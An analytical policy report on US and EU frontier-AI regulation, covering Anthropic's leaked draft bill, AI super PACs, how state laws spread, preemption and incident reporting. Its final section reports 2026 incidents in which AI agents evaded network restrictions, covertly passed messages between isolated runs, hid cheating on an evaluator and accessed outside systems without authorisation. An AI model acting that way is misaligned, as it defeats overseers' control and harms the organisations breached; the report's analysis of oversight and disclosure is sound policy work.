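| **Makes the court consider the harm that blocking a model would do** | The court need not consider the harm of leaving the model available | The power needs a guard against abuse; open to discussion |
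| **Sets the threshold at $1 billion or 50 people** | Too high | Taken from California law; probably time to reconsider |
| **Requires no licence for evaluators** | Evaluators will compete to offer the cheapest and least demanding checks | States should keep a role in setting evaluators' standards |

The critics got a firm promise only on state laws, probably in part because they could use Anthropic's own stated principles against it. Anthropic had said since 2024 that Congress should override state safety laws only in return for a very strong federal standard, but its draft would not even have let the Commerce Department set standards for evaluators. Cimino conceded that the wording was "not precise enough". Lindblom expected persuasion to work through such appeals to the other side's own principles, although Anthropic may also have been worried about its reputation shortly before a share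 offering.

The dispute over the court was harder to settle because the two sides feared different things. Anthropic feared that officials would abuse a power to halt models. Its critics had some sympathy. Hashim describes the company as the target of a capricious executive branch, and Mowshowitz thinks the government's improvised action over Fable 5, an Anthropic model, permanently damaged relations with American allies. But Mowshowitz also thinks the government should be able to block a model before arguing the case in court, because some AI disasters would be irreversible.

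Mowshowitz also found a flaw in Cimino's defence, which compared the proposed procedure to emergency action on workplace safety. Mowshowitz points out that a court can issue a temporary order against an imminent workplace danger without first notifying the employer, so the comparison supports a faster procedure than critics saw in Anthropic's draft. Cimino had chosen the example to reassure people who worry about safety, but Mowshowitz knew the law and used the example to argue for his own side.

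Other interests got less from the exchange. The draft left state civil-rights and child-safety laws alone, which matters to groups that worry about AI systems discriminating in hiring, lending or policing. But wrongly rejecting a job applicant would not count towards a threshold of 50 deaths or injuries, and the published argument was mostly about catastrophes. Opponents of regulation also have a serious case, because a start-up can less easily afford to comply with many different state laws than Anthropic can, and strict federal rules could protect large companies from competition. Cimino said some members of Congress were reluctant to pass any bill that didn't restrain regulation, so Anthropic had a practical reason to offer them something on state laws.

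The correction also depended on a leak, because outside critics had no text to examine until 16 October. A few congressional offices could have found the same faults, but they would have had to do so without the lawyers and campaigners who spotted them within a weekend.

In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a more ambitious law. It would place evaluators inside the companies and set speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems with little human help. The critics were not solely responsible for these additions. Cimino had already explained in October that the draft omitted Amodei's newest ideas only because the company was still working out whether they could become law. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reported that the proposals met "a chilly reception outside Anthropic".

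### Who can afford to argue

AI companies and their investors also tried to influence who would sit in Congress. Two networks of super PACs, committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections, led the effort in 2026. Leading the Future wants light regulation and national rules that override state laws. The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna were also among its largest donors, as Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. Public First wants stronger safeguards. Amodei gave it $1 million, and Anthropic gave millions more to an associated non-profit on condition that the money wasn't spent on elections, according to Sledge (2026) in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*.

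AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats. Their largest fight was over Alex Bores, a co-author of New York's law on frontier AI, who ran in a Democratic primary in June. By Stan's figures, Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him and Public First about $15 million for him. Bores lost despite the greater spending on his side, but the winner, Micah Lasher, also campaigned on AI safety.

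The networks then avoided close contests. Sledge found in late October that only 5 per cent of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. The most Leading the Future spent on such a race was $4.8 million in support of Darline Graham, a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina. She lost to an opponent who called her "Data Center Darline". Altman had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

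These results show that money often failed to elect candidates, but it could still affect legislation. A legislator who fears a multimillion-dollar campaign may vote to avoid one without hearing any analysis. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms, and why they say they didn't*, attributes much of the cryptocurrency industry's leverage in Congress to this fear, and thinks the election weakened it.

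The two AI networks each have enough money to answer the other, so the condition of comparable means roughly holds on the questions that divide them. But money from the AI industry supports both, and they have little reason to raise complaints that would hurt the whole industry. Civil-rights groups and people living near data centres have to raise those complaints themselves. The residents did well in November without matching the industry's resources, because they could vote directly on the data centres.

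The money behind research is harder to compare because American think tanks, unlike super PACs, generally don't have to name their donors publicly, though some connections are known. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, which usually favours lighter rules, receives money from technology companies. Open Philanthropy, a foundation financed mainly by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, gave the Center for AI Safety several million dollars in 2022 and 2023. Moskovitz was also an early investor in Anthropic, yet the Center later led a campaign against that company. A funder's interests are therefore an unreliable guide to what an institute will conclude, though they may influence which questions it studies.

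Even super PACs can obscure where their money goes. Leading the Future routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarises Sledge's findings. A watchdog group alleges that this arrangement broke disclosure rules.

Researchers have not established how much the industry changes AI policy. Kevin Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 experts for a 2024 study, *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* Fifteen of them named agenda-setting as a channel of industry influence and 13 named advocacy. These figures show which channels experts think companies use, but not how much influence companies have through them. To measure that, researchers would need to compare what companies asked for with what legislators would otherwise have done, and companies make many of these requests in private.

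### Evidence and judges

Partisan analysis works better when the facts are public. The AI networks modelled themselves on Fairshake, a cryptocurrency super PAC. After the election, a Fairshake spokesman said the PAC had backed winners in 86 of 93 races, about 92 per cent. White checked the claim against public records and found that Fairshake had won all 74 races in which its candidate was a clear or likely favourite, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. About half of its $154.5 million had gone to losing candidates.

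Nobody outside Anthropic could check a claim about one of its unreleased models in this way. Critics could find faults in the draft bill because they were arguing about its wording, which anyone could read once the bill leaked. A dispute over whether a particular model was dangerous would depend on test results that the developer controls. Milgrom and Roberts's reassuring result would then not hold, because the only advocate with the decisive fact might be the one that gains by withholding it.

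Legislators must also be able to judge what advocates tell them. The Office of Technology Assessment advised Congress on technical questions until Congress closed it in 1995. One remedy, based on Schultze's idea, would be to employ public analysts to find the cheapest way of making AI safer, whichever company or campaign that helps. By contrast, Mowshowitz expects that under Anthropic's draft, an evaluator chosen by the developer would often be the government's only source of information from inside the company. Public analysts would still have their own values, and companies could try to hire them away, but they would depend less on the people they were judging than such an evaluator would.

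### Opponents who agree on a criticism

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's share offering, critics with very different aims published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. They accused the company of warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it first, weakening its safety pledges and lobbying for "self-serving regulation". They concluded that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". The Center for AI Safety led the effort, and more than 1,000 people signed within a week, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #86*.

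The signatories included Nate Soares, whose Machine Intelligence Research Institute wants to halt the development of superintelligence, and Guillaume Verdon, a founder of a movement to accelerate AI. Both could object to self-serving regulation but mean opposite things by it. Soares presumably fears rules too weak to restrain Anthropic, while Verdon presumably fears rules strict enough to keep out its competitors.

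Agreement between such opponents is harder to dismiss as one camp's propaganda. But they signed a single text, so a thousand signatures don't show that a thousand people investigated separately, and some signatories had competing interests. Igor Babuschkin, for example, co-founded xAI and now runs another AI company. Some of the accusations are also easier to check than others. Anthropic did drop its commitment to pause unilaterally. The leaked draft is evidence of self-interested lobbying, although Anthropic also funds a group that wants stronger safeguards.

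The claim that Anthropic is unsafe is harder to test because it depends partly on what the industry would be like without it. Amodei argues that a leading company can pull its rivals towards better practices, though he admits that being ahead also speeds up the field. As evidence, he says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them, and that those companies then take more interest in those practices. The rivals could confirm or deny this, but they have little reason to help Anthropic by confirming it.

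The statement gave investors and legislators a reason to examine Anthropic's claims more closely, but it did not help legislators decide what to enact, since Soares and Verdon would probably want opposite amendments to any bill.

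## Competition and copying among jurisdictions that regulate AI

Legislators take ideas from other legislatures as well as from lobbyists. Anthropic took the threshold in its draft bill (50 people or $1 billion) from California law, and New York and Illinois had already adopted the same figures. The spread of a rule from one jurisdiction to others is called regulatory diffusion. It can give many places similar rules without anyone ordering them to agree, much as Lindblom would have expected. Whether the rules improve as they spread depends on why legislators adopt them.

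### Four ways a rule spreads

In *The Mechanisms of Policy Diffusion*, Shipan and Volden (2008) tested four explanations for how antismoking laws spread among the 675 largest American cities between 1975 and 2000. A city learns if it adopts a law because the law worked elsewhere. It responds to competition if it decides against a restaurant smoking ban for fear that smokers will eat in the next town. It imitates if it copies a city it wants to resemble, whatever the results were there. The fourth explanation is coercion, meaning pressure from a higher level of government.

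A city that learns from other cities, competes with them or imitates them is usually making what Lindblom calls a parametric adjustment, because it does not seek a response from them. Pressuring a city falls under his manipulated methods, which include authoritative prescription, such as preempting the city's law, and bargaining, such as withholding a grant until the city changes its law.

| Explanation | What Shipan and Volden looked at | Odds that a city adopts the law |
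|---|---|---|
| **Learning** | Another 10% of the state's population lives under a similar local law | 49% higher |
| **Competition** | Three equally large cities nearby lack the law | 14% lower |
| **Imitation** | The nearest bigger city has the law | About three times as high |
| **Pressure** | The state has its own similar law | 26% lower |
| **Pressure** | The state forbids local laws on the subject | 94% lower |

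These figures come from testing each explanation separately. When Shipan and Volden tested them together, a bigger neighbour's example raised the odds by only about 60 per cent, because much of what had looked like imitation was learning. Imitation also faded within two years, and large cities imitated less.

Shipan and Volden measured learning indirectly, by counting how many people already lived under a similar law, because officials can learn more when more places have tried a law. This measure is reasonable for smoking laws, which cities seldom repealed and health research supported, but AI laws are too new to have such a record. Governments can also learn about the politics of a policy. In a study of cuts to unemployment benefits in 18 developed countries, Gilardi (2010) found that governments considered both a cut's effect on unemployment and whether it was compatible with winning elections.

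### Weaker rules or stricter ones

Competition could lead to a race in which each government weakens its rules to attract business from the others. This is most likely when a company can escape a rule by moving, when moving costs less than complying, and when most of the harm falls on people outside the jurisdiction.

The political scientist David Vogel named the opposite outcome the California effect, after California's strict limits on car exhaust, which other states and eventually the federal government adopted. The legal scholar Anu Bradford later called the European Union's influence on companies and governments abroad the Brussels effect. Strict rules spread this way if the market is too large for companies to abandon, the rules cover whatever companies sell there, and the government can enforce them. It must also be cheaper for companies to meet one standard everywhere than to offer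 different versions.

Suppose a developer earns $400 million a year in a state with a strict rule. Complying for its customers there costs $30 million. It would cost another $20 million to apply the rule to customers elsewhere, or another $50 million to maintain a separate version for the state. The developer will stay in the state and apply the strict rule everywhere. If a separate version cost only $5 million, the developer would keep the weaker standard elsewhere.

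Frontier AI meets several of these conditions. Lawmakers estimate that California, New York and Illinois make up roughly 40 per cent of the American AI market (Dougherty, 2026). Moving to another state would also do little to help a company avoid regulation. The Illinois law, for instance, requires any large developer that develops, deploys or operates a frontier model even partly in the state to register, so a company that moved from Chicago to Dallas would still have to register if it deployed its model in Illinois.

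Companies can meet some rules by offering separate versions in different jurisdictions, but this is harder with others. A developer usually trains one model for all its customers, and anyone can read a safety document on its website, so rules about training and publication should spread easily beyond the jurisdiction that sets them. Rules about access are easier to confine to one jurisdiction. In June 2026 the US government blocked non-citizens from using two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable, which suggests that a developer can also withdraw a model from one state and keep selling it in the others.

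### California, New York and Illinois

California's first attempt, SB 1047, would have required developers to be able to shut their models down completely and put duties on companies that supplied computing power. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. He objected that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, and he commissioned a report on what to do instead. SB 53, which he signed a year later, mainly requires developers to publish how they manage risks.

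New York's legislature passed its RAISE Act in June 2025, but Governor Kathy Hochul did not sign it until December, after legislative leaders had agreed to rewrite it. She complained that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The original bill identified developers by their spending on computing. The rewritten version, which she signed in March 2026, uses California's revenue test and has lower penalties (Loring, *New York's RAISE Act*, 2026). Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315. The Illinois dates and penalties below come from the version the state senate passed.

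| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| **In force** | January 2026 | January 2027 | Registration in 2027, safety frameworks and audits in 2028 |
| **Models covered** | Trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations | Same | Same |
| **Developers with the most duties** | Annual revenue above $500 million | Same | Same |
| **Main duties** | Publish and follow a safety framework; report on each new model | Same | Same |
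| **Deadline for reporting serious incidents** | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| **Outside audit** | Optional | Optional | Every year |
| **Registration and fees** | No | Yes | Yes |
| **Maximum penalty** | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which follows the same template as SB 53, requires any company that trains a frontier model, whatever its size, to publish a basic report about the model and disclose serious incidents. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of nine sets of rules by the Washington think tank CSIS, describes SB 53 as covering only developers with at least $500 million in revenue.

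The number of models covered is harder to establish. In May 2026 the research group Epoch AI listed only three models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, and about fifteen between that level and the EU's lower threshold of 10²⁵. The true number above 10²⁶ is probably larger, because developers often don't disclose how much computing power they use and the Illinois definition also counts later rounds of training. A fixed threshold can also miss a dangerous model that was trained efficiently. The Center for Data Innovation's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026) warns that too broad a definition burdens fairly harmless models.

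The Illinois audit is the largest difference between the laws. The auditor can see unredacted documents, neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and payment may not depend on the result. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days. But the auditor checks whether the developer has met the law's requirements and followed its own framework, so a developer with a weak framework could pass.

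A first fine of $1 million is at most 0.2 per cent of a large developer's annual revenue, so the laws must work mainly through publicity and the threat of further regulation.

### Learning, copying or giving in to industry

Later states copied text from earlier ones. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, New York and California require identical frameworks and reports on new models and define catastrophic risk in the same way. New York's amending law, as the New York State Senate published it, repealed and replaced the original article. A related bill in the Illinois General Assembly repeats one of New York's statements of purpose almost word for word, with "General Assembly" for "legislature" and "but" for "and".

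A legislator who had studied a successful law would also want to copy it, so copied wording doesn't rule out learning. The dates are better evidence of what states could have learned. Hochul agreed to California's approach in December 2025, before SB 53 had taken effect, so New York could not have known whether it worked. Illinois had at most six months of results. Both states could have learned about the politics, because they had seen Newsom veto a demanding bill and sign a modest one. *US states converge on transparency standards for high-risk AI* (Miller 2025) reported that states had succeeded by lowering their expectations.

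There is also good evidence that California and New York gave in to industry. California's legislature added a duty to hire outside evaluators in July 2025 and then removed it. New York dropped a similar duty after what CSIS calls fierce opposition. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) attributes the weakening of SB 53 to industry lobbying. But the industry was divided. A California Assembly committee analysis lists Anthropic among the bill's supporters, while several trade groups opposed it or wanted changes.

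Companies also wanted the laws to match. OpenAI and Anthropic both welcomed the RAISE Act and thought it helpful for two large states to have similar laws, according to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*. Shipan and Volden's account of competition includes cases like this, where a government gains by having the same rule as its neighbours. This competition kept New York's rules in line with California's, but New York lost some of its stricter provisions as a result.

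Bailey (2026), who compares the three laws in *Regulating the Frontier* for the American Enterprise Institute, views the result more favorably. He considers mandatory transparency the right place to start because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. That is a good reason to keep technical standards out of a statute, but it doesn't explain why two states dropped outside evaluation, which could have shown whether the companies' published claims were true.

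Perhaps no state simply copied another, because the same people were advising all of them. CSIS reports that lawmakers in different states coordinated their bills, and that many of the same companies, researchers and campaign groups took part in each debate. *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (Dunne, 2026) describes the three laws as an apparently intentional set, with California supplying transparency, New York incident reporting and an oversight office, and Illinois audits. The laws overlap more than this suggests, since all three require transparency and incident reports. If the lawmakers did plan together, they acted more like a leading coalition than like partisans who separately adjusted to each other.

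The later states seem to have copied a law whose contents the industry had helped to limit, and Illinois then added to it. None had much chance to learn from the law's results. California may now become stricter in turn. In November 2026 Newsom proposed mandatory outside oversight, minimum safety standards, a cap on recursive self-improvement and an emergency power for the state to shut AI systems down (Rubio-Licht 2026, *Newsom pitches California AI rules as US template*). He had vetoed a bill with a shutdown requirement two years earlier. If the legislature agrees, Illinois's example may be part of the reason, though the year's incidents are another.

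### Colorado and the European Union

Colorado shows that a strict rule in a small market may not spread and may be reconsidered at home. In 2024 the state passed a broad law against discrimination by AI systems that help make important decisions, such as whom to hire or lend to. Supporters hoped other states would follow, but Miller reported that lawmakers elsewhere turned to narrower bills. In August 2025 Colorado postponed its law until June 2026, and by spring 2026 a working group convened by the governor had unanimously backed a revised framework. Center Forward (2026) lists that framework among the efforts to rethink state AI law.

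Dunne credits a federal executive order of December 2025 with rolling back or narrowing AI laws in Colorado, Utah and Texas. The order may have hastened Colorado's retreat but can't have started it, because Colorado had already postponed its law. The conditions for the California effect explain more of that retreat. Colorado is a small market, and its law put duties on the many employers and lenders that use AI as well as on the companies that sell it. Local employers have no reason to apply Colorado's rules in other states.

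The EU is a much larger market, and its rules are broader than any of the three state laws. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to evaluate them, protect them against theft, reduce serious risks and report incidents. A voluntary code of practice sets out how to comply. It calls for outside evaluation unless a model is similar to one already considered safe or the developer can't find a suitable evaluator. It also covers threats to fundamental rights and large-scale manipulation, which the American laws leave out.

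Bradford distinguishes between foreign companies that follow EU rules everywhere and foreign governments that copy those rules. There is little sign that American legislators copied the EU. According to CSIS, defining frontier AI by computing power began with President Biden's executive order of October 2023, and EU negotiators used it as a reference point. Experts and companies then carried ideas both ways between the United States and the EU. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, for example, supported SB 1047 and later led a group that worked on the EU code.

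A rival Illinois bill borrowed from Europe to limit developers' liability. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026) would have protected developers from liability for catastrophic harm that they did not cause intentionally or recklessly, as long as they published certain safety documents. A developer could have met the publication requirement by agreeing to follow the EU's safety rules. SB 315 contains no such protection and leaves existing legal remedies in place.

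The evidence about companies is mixed. OpenAI's single governance document for California and the EU fits the prediction that companies prefer one standard. But OpenAI and Anthropic had published safety frameworks in 2023, before the EU code existed, so the EU may have copied the companies' practices. Better evidence of a Brussels effect would be a costly practice that only the EU requires but companies adopt everywhere, such as testing every model for large-scale manipulation before releasing it in America.

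The European Commission also responds to pressure. In November 2025 it proposed postponing the AI Act's rules on high-risk uses, such as hiring, by up to sixteen months, while leaving the main duties on developers of general-purpose models in place. Like Colorado, the EU found it harder to keep to a timetable for the many organisations that use AI than for the few that build the largest models.

### The federal attempt to override the states

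Republicans in Congress tried in 2025 to ban most state AI regulation for ten years, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban from a budget bill. In December, President Trump issued an executive order that created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some federal funding from states with "onerous" ones. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so in Lindblom's terms this was bargaining by threat. Lawsuits can pressure a state before a court rules, because the state has to pay to defend its law and companies may delay complying while they wait. Even so, New York completed its law and Illinois passed one.

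In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft federal law that would have adopted much of the states' approach. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that it would have overridden state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years, but not laws about using or deploying them. The draft kept the states' $500 million revenue test and their definition of catastrophic risk, and raised the maximum penalty to $1 million a day. A document from Trahan's office said that the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized" and that state attorneys general could still enforce the new standards.

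Brad Carson, whose group Americans for Responsible Innovation campaigned against the draft, said it would turn the minimum set by the states into a maximum. For three years, the draft would have kept states from responding to a new danger in how companies build models. The boundary between development and deployment is also unclear, since a duty to test a model before release, for instance, concerns both.

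Supporters of preemption have two main arguments. The first is the cost of complying with many different laws. By Dunne's count, states introduced more than 1,200 AI bills in 2025 and enacted almost 150. The second is that a large state ends up regulating people who can't vote there. Thierer told Congress that California and New York should not dictate AI policy for the whole country (*Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on "AI at a Crossroads"*). In *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI*, Perault and Ramaswamy (2025) argue that some state bills may even be unconstitutional because they impose costs on other states that far outweigh their local benefits. Perault and Ramaswamy both work for Andreessen Horowitz, whose founders helped finance the campaign for preemption.

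The constitutional argument has been harder to make since 2023, when the Supreme Court upheld a California law on the treatment of pigs even though most of the farmers it affected were in other states. The democratic objection is stronger, and it applies to any California effect. Texans have no vote on a California law that may determine how a company trains the model they use. But they have no vote on the company's decision to release the model either, and for now no federal law on frontier models protects them.

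The argument about cost is weaker for frontier models than for AI in general. According to Hyperdimensional's *What's up with the States?*, it is unresolved how much harm the mix of state laws does. A developer covered by all three frontier laws can publish one framework and use the 72-hour deadline everywhere. Companies still face different registration duties, and New York's new office could write rules that diverge from California's. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) describes the New York law as another unique standard. But the burden falls on companies with at least $500 million in revenue, which can probably afford it.

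All three state laws also let developers meet certain duties by following substantially equivalent federal standards, according to Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026). Illinois accepts a federal standard only if it also requires independent audits. Accepting equivalent standards reduces duplication and avoids most of the conflict with federal law that preemption is meant to solve, without letting Congress replace a strict rule with a weak one. Within Illinois, SB 315 reserves the regulation of frontier models to the state, so cities cannot set their own rules. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* reported that by December 2026 the main federal proposals would have left stronger state laws in force.

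### Testing whether states are laboratories

Defenders of state laws often call the states laboratories of democracy, a phrase that goes back to a 1932 opinion by Supreme Court Justice Louis Brandeis. CSIS applies it to AI because state bills with demanding requirements failed while modest ones passed. That is evidence about which bills can win enough votes. To show that states act as laboratories, researchers would have to find that the laws had different results and that legislators changed their own laws in response to those results.

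Judging a law's effect by comparing jurisdictions is unusually difficult for frontier AI. Researchers can study one city's smoking ban by comparing its restaurants with those in the next city, but the same few AI developers are subject to all three frontier laws and sell much the same models in every state. If California's law makes a model safer, people in Texas benefit too, so a comparison between the two states will show no effect.

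Catastrophes are also too rare for regulators to judge a law by counting them. If a law halved the yearly chance of one from 2 per cent to 1 per cent, the chance of ten years without a catastrophe would be about 90 per cent with the law and 82 per cent without it. A decade without a catastrophe would therefore be very weak evidence that the law worked.

Researchers could still compare more frequent events. A developer that reports an incident to New York within 72 hours may report the same one to California twelve days later, and officials could check whether the earlier report was less accurate or allowed them to prevent further harm. The Illinois audits could show how often developers break their own rules. Other states would be learning if they adopted audits because the Illinois audits had found serious violations, but adopting them before the first auditor had reported would look more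 like imitation.

Some of this evidence is coming. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes SB 53 as a way to generate evidence for later policy, and California has asked its technology department to advise on whether the law still covers the right models. From January 2029, an Illinois agency must publish a yearly summary of incidents and recommend changes to the law. Academic projects have concentrated on the laws themselves. AGORA, an online archive, tags AI laws by theme so researchers can trace how provisions spread. *Trump's Proposed National AI Framework Faces Uphill Battle*, from UC Davis, describes a dataset that researchers are using to study which bills pass, how long they take and whether states influence their neighbours. Texas, Maryland and Georgia have passed the most AI laws in that dataset, and California is not in the top ten, so the number of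 laws a state passes is a poor measure of its influence. Neither project is designed to measure whether the laws make AI safer.

Preemption could interrupt the experiment before it produces results. If Congress had enacted the June draft to take effect in 2027, the law would have displaced the Illinois audits before they began and kept states from trying alternatives until 2030. The draft included audits by federally licensed organisations, so officials would still have learned something about auditing, but they would have had no state with a different system to compare with the federal one.

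## Disclosure and information sharing among developers, evaluators and governments

Rival companies, evaluators and governments have to adjust to what AI developers do, and how much they need to know about those actions depends on which of Lindblom's methods of adjustment they use.

Parametric adjustment requires the least information. A company planning around a rival's launch only has to know what the rival has released and roughly what it will do next. Deferential adjustment requires knowing what other people would consider harmful to them. A developer testing an agent has to know which outside systems the agent could reach, and the owners of those systems can't object to a test they don't know about. Bargaining usually requires the most information, because each side has to learn what the other would accept and then get proof that the other is keeping its word.

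A developer can disclose one kind of information without the others. For example, it could prove that it spent three months testing a model and still keep the test scores secret.

### When knowing more makes a race worse

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, where the best performer always wins, telling teams about one another's skill can make a race more dangerous. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, let luck affect the outcome and found that the effect of information can then reverse.

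Two states compete to build a powerful but dangerous technology. As in the older model, each has a capability, *x*, between 0 and *µ*, and chooses a safety level, *s*, and its payoffs depend on enmity, or how much it minds the other winning. Its performance is *k* = *x* − *s*, and state 1 wins with probability

1 / (1 + exp[−*m*(*k*₁ − *k*₂)]).

Here *m* is decisiveness, or how much a lead in performance affects who wins. If *m* is 0, each competitor is equally likely to win, and if *m* is very large, the better performer almost always wins.

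The table shows the chance of disaster, worked out from these formulas, when enmity is 0.9 and each state knows both capabilities.

| Decisiveness (*m*) | The states are exactly level | One state is a full point ahead |
|---|---|---|
| **2** | 0% | 5% |
| **5** | 56% | 10% |
| **10** | 78% | 9% |

When states know they are equally capable and a small lead would decide the race, they cut their precautions drastically. If one state is well ahead, it can take complete or nearly complete precautions, and most of the remaining danger comes from the laggard, which skimps on them and occasionally wins. Publishing capabilities therefore helps when it reveals a wide gap and does harm when it reveals a close race that a small lead would decide.

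Emery-Xu and colleagues compared public information with private information, where each state knows only its own capability, by averaging over all possible capabilities. With *µ* = 1.44 and enmity of 0.9, public information is safer when *m* is below about 6 and more dangerous above that. If the better performer is certain to win, the difference at those values is negligible, with a 49 per cent chance of disaster either way. But with *µ* = 3, the chance is 27 per cent with public information and 13 per cent with private.

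Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate their model with the missile race of the 1950s. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. American officials believed they were far behind and rushed to catch up, but in 1961 they learned that the Soviet Union had 4 intercontinental missiles while the United States had 40. Emery-Xu and colleagues treat this as a race with private information and think credible Soviet disclosure might have prevented it. The example may be a better illustration of false information than of secrecy, since the Americans were reacting to a boast and to bad intelligence estimates.

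The model fits AI better when it is extended so that the loser's technology can also cause a disaster, since every AI developer runs risky systems whether or not it is ahead. In this extension, both states take fewer precautions than in the basic version, because each gets less of the benefit of its own care.

The model covers only information about capability. A company can learn that a rival's monitoring failed without learning which of them is ahead. But an incident report can reveal both the failure and the rival's capability. If an agent broke into another company, for example, the report also shows what the agent can do.

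One side can also offer information in exchange for the other's restraint. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models a pact in which a laggard agrees not to pursue one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. The pact can sometimes be self-enforcing, with no authority above the two sides.

### Where reports go

Four channels were open to developers and governments in 2026.

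| Channel | Who receives the information | Deadline | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| **California's SB 53** | The state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | A yearly anonymised summary, starting in 2027 |
| **EU code of practice** | The European Commission's AI Office and, where relevant, national authorities | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | No duty to publish |
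| **Frontier Model Forum** | Other member companies | None announced | Little, since the exchanges are confidential |
| **Network of government AI institutes** | Member institutes | None | Whatever the institutes choose to publish |

The New York and Illinois reporting duties were not yet in force. California also requires large developers to send it regular summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. The state can share incident reports with the federal government, but they are exempt from California's public records law.

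Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, in 2023. In March 2025 it announced that its members, which by then included Amazon and Meta, had signed an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. The agreement helps competitors warn each other about common weaknesses, but it gives outsiders no rights.

The institutes' network dates from 2024 and includes bodies from the United States, Britain, the EU, Japan and Australia, but not China. Its members compare testing methods and run joint tests, though they have no general duty to tell one another about incidents.

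### A registry of planned responses

Most of these channels are used to report what has already happened. In *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, published in March 2026, Mengesha argues that developers, governments and others also need to know in advance what each would do in a crisis, so that they don't have their most important conversations for the first time during one.

He proposes a Scenario Response Registry, run by a public authority. An independent panel would write scenarios, such as a model that copies itself out of its developer's control. Developers, cloud companies, operators of critical infrastructure and government agencies would each file a plan stating what would trigger a response, what they would do and what resources they had set aside. The authority would compare the plans and look for gaps and conflicts. Companies with good plans might get easier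 access to government contracts, and a company that failed to act when its own trigger was met could forfeit a bond.

For instance, a developer might plan to disconnect a runaway agent by asking a cloud company to shut off some servers, while the cloud company's plan requires a court order first. The registry could reveal that conflict months before the servers had to be shut off.

Mengesha's evidence is mostly analogy. Nuclear regulators share a scale for classifying accidents, governments must notify the World Health Organization of certain outbreaks, and American agencies act as standing points of contact for sectors such as energy. These arrangements show that rivals can agree on procedures without agreeing on much else, though Mengesha concedes that countries have promised more under the health rules than they can carry out. He also cites experiments on climate cooperation, in which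 people stopped contributing when they didn't know how much was needed to avert a catastrophe. The experiments support the registry only in part, because it would show how others planned to respond, not how close a catastrophe was.

He acknowledges that the registry could fail if companies filed impressive plans they could not carry out, or if powerful interests kept awkward scenarios off the list. He suggests starting with a few willing participants and holding regular exercises to test whether they could carry out their plans.

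### The agent incidents of 2026

Between May and July 2026, agents in OpenAI's internal training and tests got around network restrictions, passed messages between runs meant to stay separate, and tried to hide that they had cheated an evaluator. Rosenbacke and colleagues recount that when OpenAI wiped the agents' message board, the agents built another within days. Rosenbacke and colleagues think developers should record how long it takes to explain a warning sign, since nobody can use a warning before someone understands it. In this case, engineers saw the first sign in May, and an audit explained it two months later, in July.

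OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face in July, the month it took place. *OpenAI Agents' Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the extent of the agents' cooperation before the attack became public only later, and that members of Congress demanded urgent action.

In June an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, but the government did not hear of it until September, Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". The dates alone don't show how much of the delay came from slow detection, which better monitoring would fix, and how much came from slow notification, which a legal deadline would fix.

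OpenAI's July disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic scanned about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests in which its model Claude might have had internet access, and on 30 July it reported three cases of Claude gaining unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. In August, while gathering records for METR, Anthropic found transcripts that the scan had missed, which contained a fourth case, from January. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a much wider search that followed. Software checked about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that it flagged. This search found the same four cases and no others of similar severity.

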